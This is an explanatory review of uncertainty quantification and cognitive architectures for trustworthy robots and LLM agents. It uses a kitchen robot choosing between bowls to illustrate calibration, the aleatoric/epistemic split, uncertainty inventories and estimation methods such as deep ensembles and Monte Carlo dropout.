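# Uncertainty Quantification and Cognitive Architectures for Trustworthy Robots and Autonomous Agents

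## What uncertainty quantification and cognitive architectures are, and why both are open problems

Uncertainty quantification means expressing uncertainty as numbers or sets of possible answers, and reducing it to an acceptable level. Engineers use it on physical systems, for instance to show that a measured response will very probably stay below a safety threshold. It is harder to apply to robots and software agents, because they learn much of their behaviour from data and act in places their designers could not fully foresee. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for how perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action work together in such an agent. Both subjects are relevant whenever a machine has to detect that it may be wrong and respond.

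*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a person telling a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot plans with a large language model, a program trained to predict text, and such models can produce a wrong plan with full confidence. The robot ought to ask which bowl the person means. To do so reliably, without asking about everything, it needs both an estimate of its uncertainty and a design that uses that estimate.

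### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the situation, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. If a robot is asked for "the bowl" and there are two, its doubt about which one is meant is aleatoric, because training on ten times as many kitchens would still leave two candidates. If its vision model was trained on few enamelled bowls and cannot identify what a grey one is made of, that doubt is epistemic.

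The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty blurs once a robot can speak. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that any doubt the conversation so far cannot resolve is aleatoric at that moment, but also epistemic because another question might resolve it. They draw on an older engineering argument that the two labels only record which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) examines the same problem in agents that use tools and act in simulated households.

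The definitions also conflict when no conversation is involved. Suppose the robot has narrowed its hypotheses about a new owner to two: this person always means the plastic bowl, or always means the metal one. Epistemic uncertainty is maximal if researchers measure it by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if they count the hypotheses, because so few remain. Other researchers measure the distance from training examples, so their answer depends on the data. Kirchhof and colleagues work through a simplified version of this case. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In practice, estimating both may therefore provide little more information than estimating one.

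Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the terms, which they find useful for conveying what an estimate is for and for choosing which data to collect next, provided that people state their definition. Most cases can be settled by asking whether more training data would reduce the uncertainty. By that test, uncertainty about the ambiguous word "bowl" is aleatoric, whatever questions the robot may later ask.

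### Calibration

Many models attach a confidence score to their output, but the score may not match how often they are right. A model is calibrated if outputs given confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. When the kitchen robot is 80% sure which bowl to pick, it should be right about 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues use "calibrated confidence" in a related sense, to mean that the robot should seek enough help to reach a success rate the user has chosen. They also require it to ask for as little help as possible, since a robot that asked about every step could meet almost any target.

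A robot that succeeds at half its jobs and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which jobs will fail. The ability to separate failures from successes is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

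Current agents often do badly on this measure. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, on simulated customer-service tasks in retail and telecoms. It gave each attempt three confidence scores, two based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and one on the confidence the model stated. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Stronger models have appeared since, but in this test high task success did not guarantee a high AUROC. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of the telecoms tasks, yet its AUROC there was only 0.58 to 0.66, although this estimate is rough because there were so few failures.

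### Cognitive architectures

Most robot designs start from a loop of sensing, planning and acting. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (March 2022), Harald Rueß of the research institute fortiss expands this loop into five faculties. For a robot in the kitchen, perception finds the bowls, and interpretation updates an internal model of the room and of the robot itself. Imagination, as Rueß calls it, projects what would happen if the robot put the metal bowl in the microwave. Action selects and pursues goals, and learning revises the stored models afterwards.

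Researchers agree on little beyond this outline. Rueß notes that the field has no clear definition of a cognitive architecture and no general theory of cognition, and that researchers have built several hundred architectures on differing premises from computer science, psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. Soar and ACT-R are among the best known. Allen Newell's criteria for a cognitive architecture include real-time behaviour, a large knowledge base, self-awareness and realisation in a brain, though few robot builders would insist on the last two.

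How an architecture stores information directly affects how it handles uncertainty. Some architectures store everything in a single format, which is elegant but limits what they can express. Others mix several formats and methods of inference, and their builders struggle to fit the parts together. A mixed design has to preserve a neural network's probabilities when it passes them to a planner that may work with plain facts and rules.

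### Why conventional safety engineering falls short

Engineers already know how to make aircraft and cars acceptably safe, but Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that the established methods rest on assumptions that do not hold for learning machines. These methods assume that the system behaves deterministically, so that tests can be repeated, that it operates under well-defined conditions, and that a responsible human can take over. Certification also requires a complete and correct specification before operation begins. The main software safety standards for aircraft (DO-178C) and cars (ISO 26262) therefore do not readily apply to learning machines.

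Rueß and Burton give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The car has to act faster than any driver could, so a human can't serve as a backup. It makes its own judgements from learned models, which makes it harder to test. It also drives on open roads, where nobody can list every situation in advance. They cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, caused by a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle.

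*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety arguments already handle probabilities, partial observation, humans in the loop and changing conditions. The difference it identifies is that developers of many AI systems discover capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand, so an assessor has no full specification to trace the behaviour back to, and often doesn't understand the components either.

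Conventional human fallback relies on a person who is watching and ready to take over. A household robot's owner may be in the next room but not watching, so the robot needs an estimate of its own reliability to decide when to call for help. Human attention can also run short, as it did when a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 caused a surge of requests from Waymo's driverless taxis to remote staff.

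Engineers can partly address the problem by restricting what the learned part may do, or by collecting so many driving scenarios that the road becomes a kind of "digital rail". They can also pair the learned controller with a simpler, safer one and switch between them. Rueß and Burton think these measures suffice only for a rather small class of systems. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) similarly argues that the problem is too complex for traditional model-based techniques and that end-to-end machine learning is not trustworthy enough, so designers should combine the two and rely more on checks during operation. Switching between controllers is perhaps the most promising of these ideas, but it needs a trigger, and an estimate of the learned controller's uncertainty is an obvious candidate.

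Rueß and Burton propose treating determinism as the special case in which uncertainty is zero. Engineers would keep their proven methods for the deterministic parts of a system and manage uncertainty explicitly in the rest.

### Rueß's agenda

Rueß's report applies this thinking to what he calls embodied systems, which are increasingly autonomous, self-learning machines and software that act in the real world, often cooperating with others. He names uncertainty quantification and cognitive architectures among the urgent challenges in engineering them. The others are robust and human-centred AI, machines that form working groups by themselves, and continual analysis and assurance.

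For uncertainty quantification he sets out five activities:

1. Identify all relevant sources of uncertainty. In the kitchen these include the instruction, the camera, the vision model and the grip.
2. Quantify each of them adequately.
3. Understand how uncertainty accumulates along chains of computation, both forwards from causes to effects and backwards from observations to causes.
4. Reduce the overall uncertainty below an acceptable level. Rueß gives the example of less than one hazardous behaviour in a billion operations.
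5. Manage incremental change, since a robot that keeps learning makes old estimates stale.

A table in the report breaks the work into six engineering challenges. The kitchen examples here are added for illustration.

| Challenge | What engineers need | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ways to construct and maintain the set of states known to be safe, and to derive requirements for learned components from it | Decide what may go in the microwave, and how often vision may misjudge a material |
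| Prediction | Ways to find and measure sources of uncertainty and calculate their effect on the whole system | Predict how often metal will reach the microwave |
| Assurance | Evidence-based arguments that support safety claims and answer doubts about them | Argue from test results that the remaining fire risk is acceptable |
| Design | Reusable patterns of argument for different architectures, and ways to assemble a system together with its safety argument | Add a new gripper without starting the argument afresh |
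| Analysis | Measures of uncertainty in learned components, and of how much each kind of test reduces it | Find out how much doubt a thousand simulated kitchens remove |
| Maintenance | Ways to update the system and its safety argument as it learns | Recheck the estimates after the robot learns to use a new oven |

Rueß insists that the uncertainty to reduce is that of the whole system, more than that of any one component. A calculation from Rueß and Burton shows why. Call perception "faulty" when it violates its specification, and call it a "failure" when the whole system acts unsafely. If faulty perception is the only possible cause of failure, then

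P(failure) = P(failure | faulty) × P(faulty).

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot misjudges a bowl's material in 2% of jobs and that a quarter of those mistakes end with metal in the microwave. Then 0.5% of jobs fail this way. A better vision model would lower that rate, and so would a planner that looked again before closing the door, even with the same vision model. The calculation leaves out failures with other causes, such as a planner that chooses badly from correct information. It also leaves out behaviour that arises only when the parts interact, which Rueß and Burton count among the main difficulties of complex systems.

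As of 2022, Rueß found no comprehensive set of methods and tools for designing embodied systems on this basis.

### How the two subjects depend on each other

An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if some part of the system acts on it. In Rueß and Burton's braking example, the car is unsure exactly where another vehicle is, so it starts additional sensing and then chooses its braking manoeuvre. It can do this only because the component that selects actions receives the uncertainty along with the position. If that component received only the position, a better uncertainty estimate would not change how the car brakes.

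The dependence runs the other way too, since an architecture cannot respond to a doubt it does not represent. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes an agent that separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the state of the world. In simplified notation, with A for the agent's next action and G for the user's goal, the split is

H(A) = I(A; G) + H(A | G).

H(A) is the entropy of the next action, which is 0 when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. If the agent learned the goal G, this entropy would fall by I(A; G) on average, leaving H(A | G).

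If the owner is equally likely to mean either bowl and the robot can tell the bowls apart, the total is 1 bit, all of it in the goal term, and the robot should ask which one the owner wants. If the owner asked for the plastic bowl but the two look alike, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is in the other term, and the robot should inspect the bowls. An architecture that passed on only the total could not choose between asking and inspecting. The method deals with the user's goal first, checks the world once the goal is clear enough, and proceeds when both terms are below their thresholds.

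In this method, the goal term is called aleatoric and the world term epistemic. A well-known formula by Depeweg and colleagues has the same form, with candidate models in place of goals, but its disagreement term is called epistemic. The reversed labels do little harm because each term leads to its own action. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly advise starting with the practical task and treating estimators as tools for it, whatever their labels.

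### The problem restated for general-purpose robots

Rueß wrote before robots ran on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. In their research agenda *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (September 2026), Sinha, Dixit and colleagues restate the problem for robots that might cook, clean and repair a car. They name three technical challenges. The first is calibration, especially for models that nobody can analyse from the inside and in situations unlike their training. The second is relevance to the task. A robot heating a bowl should pause if it is unsure what the bowl is made of, but not if it is unsure of the counter's colour. The third is turning uncertainty estimates into action, such as withdrawing, asking a person, exploring, or telling developers which data to collect next.

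Relevance is the main addition to Rueß's five activities. A general-purpose robot is uncertain about many things at once, most of which do not matter to its current task. Sinha and colleagues also warn against relying on uncertainty estimates alone for safety, because they will probably miss some dangerous situations, and a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm the people meant to help it. Architecture brings its own risks, since a mismatch at the interface between a high-level planner and a low-level controller can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce in isolation.

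Some familiar methods of quantifying uncertainty are impractical for foundation models. Training several copies of a model and comparing their answers takes too much computation at that size. Measuring how far a new situation lies from the training data requires access to those data, which robot builders rarely have. Sinha and colleagues therefore favour lightweight methods that treat the model as a black box and assume little about where its data came from.

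They also ask what it would mean for something to be "out-of-distribution", or unfamiliar, "for the internet". With a small training set, engineers can get a workable answer by comparing a new image with the old ones. A model trained on web-scale data has probably been trained on many pictures of metal bowls and many warnings about microwaves, but the robot's arm may never have lifted a wet steel bowl from a crowded sink. Unfamiliarity may then make sense only relative to a component and a task, since a bowl that is familiar to the component that names it can still be new to the one that has to pick it up.

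## Listing what the system could be wrong about

Engineers can only quantify the uncertainties they have identified, so they start by listing them. Rueß's list for embodied systems goes well beyond sensor noise. It covers the operating context (how many objects and people are around, and which), the hazards, the learned components, the robot's internal models, and the intentions and strategies of other people and machines. It also includes the controller, which may choose partly at random, and the safety envelope, which is the set of states that engineers regard as safe. If they define that set wrongly, a robot can stay inside it and still do harm.

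Learned components are on the list for several reasons. A model that generalises from examples is a hypothesis that nobody can prove correct. Its training data specify which situations it should expect and how it should interpret them, but they may represent real kitchens badly. Training also searches for good settings partly at random, and the result can be wrong even on the training examples. Rueß adds that it is also uncertain how doubts about the data combine with doubts about the training.

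There is no standard way to list what a system could be wrong about. In *Surveying Uncertainty Representation*, Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 publications relevant to cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls physical processes. For the "location" of an uncertainty alone, they found nine definitions under five names. The definitions listed 26 locations, 24 of which varied in meaning. They call this a "jungle of terminology". One of the simpler schemes they describe, by Ramirez and colleagues, sorts uncertainties by whether they enter with the requirements (such as a badly worded rule about microwaves), during design, or in operation (such as steam on the camera lens).

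### Five sources for agents built on language models

An inventory is more useful if it links each source to a response. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, do this for LLM agents, which are large language models that plan, use tools and act over many steps. They name five sources:

- Aleatoric uncertainty, such as an instruction with several valid readings. The agent should ask for clarification.
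- Epistemic uncertainty, such as a missing or outdated fact. The agent should look the fact up or defer to someone else.
- Noise from tools and the environment, such as an unreliable online service, contradictory search results or a partial view of the scene. The agent should verify the result, repeat the query or consult an outside source.
- Accumulated error, such as an early misreading on which later steps build. The agent should replan or return to an earlier point, and it helps to intervene early.
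- Errors passed between agents, such as several agents agreeing on something false. The system should weigh their claims, use an arbiter or keep dissenting views on record.

An agent that accepts a confident claim from another agent also takes on the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where the claim came from. Agents that share a training history can agree because they make the same mistake, so counting their votes can mislead. How errors accumulate across steps also depends on how the errors at different steps are correlated.

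The five categories overlap. Noise from a tool, for instance, is aleatoric from the agent's viewpoint at that step. The list omits hazards that the designers overlooked and faulty specifications, so a robot builder needs Rueß's list as well.

### An inventory for the two bowls

Combining the two lists gives an inventory like this for the kitchen robot. The entries are illustrative.

| Source | Type | Sign | Response |
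|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "the bowl" fits two objects | Aleatoric | Two plans fit the words equally well | Ask the owner |
| Camera: steam blurs the image | Aleatoric in a single image | Readings change from frame to frame | Wait, or look from another angle |
| State of the kitchen: a third bowl may stand behind the kettle | Epistemic | Part of the counter is out of view | Move and look |
| Vision model: it has learned from few enamelled bowls | Epistemic | The bowl resembles few training images | Test it with a magnet now, and add training images later |
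| Owner's intentions: a hand moves towards the same bowl | Partly both | The movement departs from the robot's prediction | Pause and let the person finish |
| Another machine: the microwave reports that it is empty | Epistemic | The report conflicts with the camera image | Open the door and check |
| Earlier steps: the robot mislabelled a bowl a minute ago | Epistemic | The bowl's weight does not match its label | Go back and identify it again |
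| Hazards: engineers considered metal but not sealed lids | Epistemic | Near misses, or incidents in other homes | Extend the hazard analysis |
| Specification: the rule bans metal, but some plastics melt | Epistemic | The robot obeys every rule and still does damage | Rewrite the rule and retest |

The robot can detect signs of most of these doubts while it works. It often can't detect a missing hazard or a bad rule, because it can be right about everything it estimates and still cause harm. Engineers have to look for those by reviewing the design and studying incidents. The entries also interact. If the camera misses a third bowl, the robot will ask the owner to choose between the other two, but the owner may want the third.

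### Using language models to extend the list

Practitioners often rely on intuition and experience with similar machines to list what a system could be wrong about. In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help make these lists for self-adaptive robots, which change their own behaviour or configuration as conditions change. The four cases were a robot that takes laptops apart for refurbishment, three mobile robots that make indoor deliveries, a robot that loads and unloads a factory machine, and an autonomous ship whose motion has to be predicted.

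The researchers gave ten models the requirements documents for each case, along with seven questions about sources of uncertainty, their effects and possible remedies. They pooled the distinct answers and hid which model had written each one. Two practitioners per case, one senior and one junior, then rated their agreement with the answers. The practitioners agreed with 63–76% of answers for the factory robot and 83–88% for the delivery robots, depending on the model, with the other two cases in between. They also said some of the uncertainties were realistic ones they had not considered.

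The disagreements are harder to interpret because people who worked only on development often could not judge a problem that arises in operation, so they disagreed or stayed neutral. Some of the answers they rejected may have been right.

Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2026) went on to build a tool called RoboULM, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*. An engineer gives a large language model the requirements and enters a question. The model's answer classifies the uncertainty along 12 dimensions, including its type, its severity, the stage at which it arises and whether it spreads to other components. The engineer can then score each part of the answer from 1 to 10, give an example from experience, or point to an entry in the tool's taxonomy, UncerTax. The model uses this feedback to revise its answer.

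Sixteen practitioners tried RoboULM for 40 minutes each. They worked on a fleet of mobile robots, a laptop disassembly robot, a factory robot that shares its space with people, and a research ship. On average, they rated its overall usefulness 3.75 out of 5 and its structured prompts 4.25, but the model's responses only 3.56. The model sometimes produced a new answer when they wanted a better version of the old one, or explained the taxonomy instead of applying it.

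Neither study measured what the models missed, so they don't show how close language models come to completing an inventory. Measuring that would require a reference list, such as the problems that later turned up in operation, but both studies relied on practitioners' opinions. Language models can probably lengthen an inventory with little effort, and the much stronger models released since these studies may well find more.

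### Does the aleatoric and epistemic split hold up?

UncerTax classifies the error of a sensor rated at ±0.5 mm as epistemic, because the engineer does not know exactly how that particular sensor behaves. Across a factory's output, the same error looks like random variation between parts. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) lists randomness in dimensions among the sources of aleatory uncertainty, the engineers' usual term for aleatoric.

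A second look can also remove uncertainty that seemed random. If glare spoils one camera image, no amount of reasoning about that image will reveal what the bowl is made of, but a picture from another angle might. Lin and colleagues make the same point about an agent that can repeat a query to an unreliable service. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the toss as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

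The choice of model also matters, because a model that tracks more variables can reveal structure in what looked like noise, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026). Kirchhof and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to classify model bias, the error that comes from choosing too simple a model, as aleatoric or epistemic.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) demonstrates the effect on a classification problem with known true probabilities. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 examples. Networks with only one or two hidden units, the internal nodes that do the computing, were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have removed the excess, so on the usual view it would count as noise in the data, but larger networks removed it. Alamri and colleagues conclude that engineers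 should ask whether more data, more computation or a larger model would reduce an uncertainty.

In a related experiment, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and its uncertainty rose towards the correct level as the number of examples grew. A falling uncertainty estimate therefore does not prove that a model has improved.

Asking whether more training data would help is still a workable test, but the answer depends on where the data come from. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In a kitchen version of it, suppose a new range of bowls is either all microwave-safe or all unsafe, with equal probability. The robot has data only on other bowls, which carry no information about the new range. A million more such examples would leave its uncertainty at 1 bit, but testing one bowl from the new range would remove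 it.

All of this uncertainty is epistemic under the standard measure, which is how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but none of it is under the standard definition, which is uncertainty that more training data removes. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and so divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only a different source of data reduces. The distinction matters to anyone who runs a fleet of robots, because if only a tiny share of the fleet's data comes from the new bowls, the number of examples it needs grows in inverse proportion to that share.

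Researchers disagree about how to respond to such problems. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends replacing the split with a measure of uncertainty derived from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Sale and colleagues, whom Alamri and colleagues quote, defend the split and attribute its apparent failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Young's proof does not settle the disagreement, because a defender can give up the standard definition and keep the terms. For an inventory, it seems safest to record separately what would reduce each doubt. Mäkelburg and colleagues do this in their scheme, where reducibility is separate from type and can be full, partial, absent or unknown.

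### Why engineers still use it

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accept that the labels depend on the modeller but still find them useful because they show where more data or a better model could help. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) also uses this distinction to choose appropriate modelling techniques.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen put more weight on another reason, which is that shared ignorance makes events depend on each other. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of misjudging a bowl. If its errors are independent, the chance of misjudging two in a row is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Suppose instead that engineers are 98% sure the vision model can handle this type of bowl. If it can't, it will misjudge every one, in every home with the same robot. The chance of misjudging any one bowl is still 2%, but so is the chance of misjudging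 two in a row, which is fifty times higher than if the errors were independent.

Li and colleagues show that a single failure probability can hide uncertainty about the numbers used to calculate it. In their example, a structure fails when the load exceeds its strength. If strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, the probability of failure is 0.27%. That figure assumes that engineers know the averages exactly. If the true average strength were 45, the probability would be about 1%. Separating uncertainty about the averages from the variation in load and strength yields a range or distribution of failure probabilities, and helps engineers find which quantity they most need to measure better. Li and colleagues observe that engineers often mix the two.

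*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the agent has to decide immediately.

### What nobody thought to list

An inventory can include only the gaps in knowledge that someone has noticed. Mäkelburg and colleagues describe a scale of "orders of ignorance" that runs from certainty, through known uncertainties and gaps in knowledge, to gaps people are unaware of. The kitchen table can't include gaps of that last kind, because someone had to notice each entry to list it.

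*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives two examples with serious consequences. Engineers analysed the seals on the space shuttle Challenger with models that gave too little weight to the effect of temperature, and the temperature on launch day was outside the range they had calibrated the models for. Financial risk models before 2008 did not generate a scenario in which mortgages in distant regions failed together, so more careful confidence intervals would not have revealed it.

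Some of the language models' answers surprised the practitioners, which suggests that the models can identify uncertainties people may not have considered. But RoboULM works from requirements documents, and its taxonomy came from a survey of practitioners and from model answers that practitioners had approved. An uncertainty missing from those materials could easily be missing from the new list too.

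Suppose the kitchen inventory sorts bowls into plastic, metal and ceramic, and the owner has a ceramic bowl with a gold rim. The vision model correctly classifies the bowl as ceramic with 99% confidence, no rule in the planner forbids microwaving it, and the rim sparks. Better calibration would not have helped, because the classification was correct. Engineers can add gold rims to the list afterwards. Until then, only a safeguard that does not depend on the list, such as a sensor that cuts the power when it detects a spark, can limit the damage.

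## Estimating the uncertainty of a learned model

Once engineers have listed what a system could be wrong about, they need to estimate how uncertain each item is, which is hardest for learned components. A vision network attaches a probability to each label, such as 95% plastic and 5% metal for a bowl. But another network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, might give 60% plastic for the same bowl, and the first network's output would not reveal the disagreement. Many of the methods below try to measure that disagreement, and others look for a signal that takes less computation and tends to accompany it.

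### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Suppose engineers have several trained networks, each of which gives probabilities for the bowl's material. They average these predictions and calculate the entropy of the average, which is the total uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues' formula from 2018 splits the total:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information.

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions, and it counts as aleatoric. The mutual information, which counts as epistemic, is how much an engineer would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. Engineers calculate it by subtracting the first term from the total. Three cases with two models show how the split works.

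| Model A (plastic/metal) | Model B (plastic/metal) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. In the first row, each model assigns equal probability to the two materials. In the second, each model assigns 90% to one material (an entropy of 0.47 bits), but the models differ on which one, so more than half of the total is epistemic.

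The third row shows a weakness of the formula, which gives almost no epistemic uncertainty even though the two models favour different materials. Wimmer and colleagues raised this criticism in 2023, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews it along with alternatives that compare the models in pairs. One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is sensitive to disagreement, but it can grow without limit when one model gives almost no probability to an answer to which another gives a non-negligible probability. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence stays between 0 and 1 bit but responds less to disagreement.

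The first row can also be misleading. Two models that have learned nothing about enamelled bowls may both predict 50/50, and the formula will then count their uncertainty as aleatoric even though it comes from a lack of knowledge.

For quantities such as distances, engineers split the variance instead. Suppose two models estimate the distance to the bowl's rim as 30 cm and 34 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average of their variances, 1 cm², is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their two estimates, 4 cm², is the epistemic part. The robot should probably look again rather than reach for the midpoint.

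### Comparing several versions of a network

The formula needs several models, and a Bayesian neural network is the most principled way to get them. An ordinary network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over them. Engineers start from a prior, which expresses which weights are plausible before training, and use the data to update it to a posterior. The prediction then averages over all possible weights w in proportion to their posterior probability:

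p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where x is the image, y the label and D the training data. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so engineers approximate it in one of three ways:

- Variational inference usually gives each weight its own bell curve and learns the curve's centre and width. This doubles the number of parameters, and each prediction takes several passes through the network with freshly drawn weights.
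- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples that come ever closer to the true posterior, at a much higher cost.
- The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network and fits a bell curve around its weights, based on how sharply the training error rises as the weights move. Engineers can apply it to the last layer alone without retraining, but it then treats everything the earlier layers extracted from the image as certain.

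The posterior of a large neural network has many separate peaks, each a different way to fit the data, and approximations that need less computation usually describe only the area around one of them. Fort and colleagues proposed in 2020 that this was why Bayesian neural networks had done worse than expected in benchmarks.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes much less computation. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same image through the network many times, averaging the results and measuring their spread. This adds no computation to training. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, with 20 passes per prediction.

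The thinned-out networks that dropout produces share their weights and behave alike, so dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. The estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers usually choose to stop the network from memorising its examples rather than to estimate uncertainty. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), researchers now generally consider dropout less well calibrated than ensembles and Laplace methods.

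A deep ensemble is simpler than either. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starts and average their predictions. Each network tends to settle on a different peak, so their disagreement is informative. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard in deep learning. Five members are common, and adding more helps little. Five networks require five times the computation, memory and storage of one.

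The members of an ensemble can all agree on a wrong answer. They learn from the same photographs, and if few of those show enamelled bowls, every member may mistake enamel for plastic. Ensembles also owe part of their reputation to comparisons with poorly calibrated individual networks. Rahaman and Thiery found in 2021 that the advantage narrows once engineers calibrate those networks properly.

### Estimates from a single pass

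Running a network 5 or 20 times may be too slow for a robot that has to react while its arm is moving. Evidential networks need only one pass. They output an amount of evidence for each possible answer, and engineers use these amounts to calculate the probability of each answer and an overall uncertainty. In the version Sensoy and colleagues published in 2018, engineers add 1 to each amount, then divide each adjusted amount by their total to get the probabilities. Evidence of 8 for plastic and 0 for metal becomes 9 and 1, or 90% and 10%. Evidence of 80 and 8 becomes 81 and 9, which is also 90% and 10%. The uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by the same total, so it is 2/10 = 0.2 in the first case and 2/90, or about 0.02, in the second. The adjusted amounts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities.

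The method's main problem is that the training photographs have correct labels but no correct amounts of evidence to learn from. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 proof that networks with different epistemic estimates can reach the same training loss, so the loss alone does not determine the estimate. The estimate's scale depends heavily on an extra term that engineers add to the loss. Basic evidential networks also tend to be overconfident on inputs very unlike their training data. Prior networks, a related design, counter this overconfidence by training on deliberately unfamiliar examples. This works to the extent that those examples resemble what the robot later encounters.

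The last family measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Pixels are a poor basis for that, because a shadow changes thousands of them, so engineers use activations, the values that the network's internal units produce:

1. They run the training images through the network and record the activations of a late layer.
2. For each class, they calculate the average activations μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the activations vary around that average.
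3. For a new image with activations h, they calculate (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ). This squared Mahalanobis distance is large when h departs from the average in a direction in which the training images rarely varied.
4. If the distance to even the nearest class is large, they treat the image as unfamiliar.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses such a measure to estimate epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the network's output to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

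Ordinary training doesn't require a network to preserve differences that don't affect the labels, so an unfamiliar object can produce the same activations as a familiar one. Engineers constrain training so that very different images remain far apart in activation space. SNGP, a single network that combines this constraint with an output layer that becomes less certain with distance from the training images, roughly matched an ensemble on calibration and on recognising unfamiliar images. The reliability of such estimates still varies with the network's design and training. Distance also measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to error. For example, a bright orange bowl may be far from all the training images but still easy to identify as plastic.

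### How the estimators compare on damaged images

A kitchen camera will eventually steam up, so engineers need to know how these estimates change when the input gets worse. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison in 2019, using images with increasingly severe corruption. In Gillis and Trappenberg's account, estimates from ensembles worsened least, and dropout generally did worse. Good calibration on ordinary images only weakly predicted good calibration on corrupted ones.

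Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol with newer methods in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* They trained networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested them on clean and heavily corrupted images. They measured calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which the next section explains. The last column shows how well each method's uncertainty separated the familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers.

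| Method | Gap, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Gap, corrupted images | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The ensemble had the best calibration in both conditions, but its calibration gap was about thirty times larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. If all of the gap on corrupted images was overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 78%, while its accuracy was 57.5%. An ensemble therefore reduces overconfidence under shift but does not come close to removing it. Dropout improved calibration, but it was no better than a single network at detecting that the house numbers were unfamiliar.

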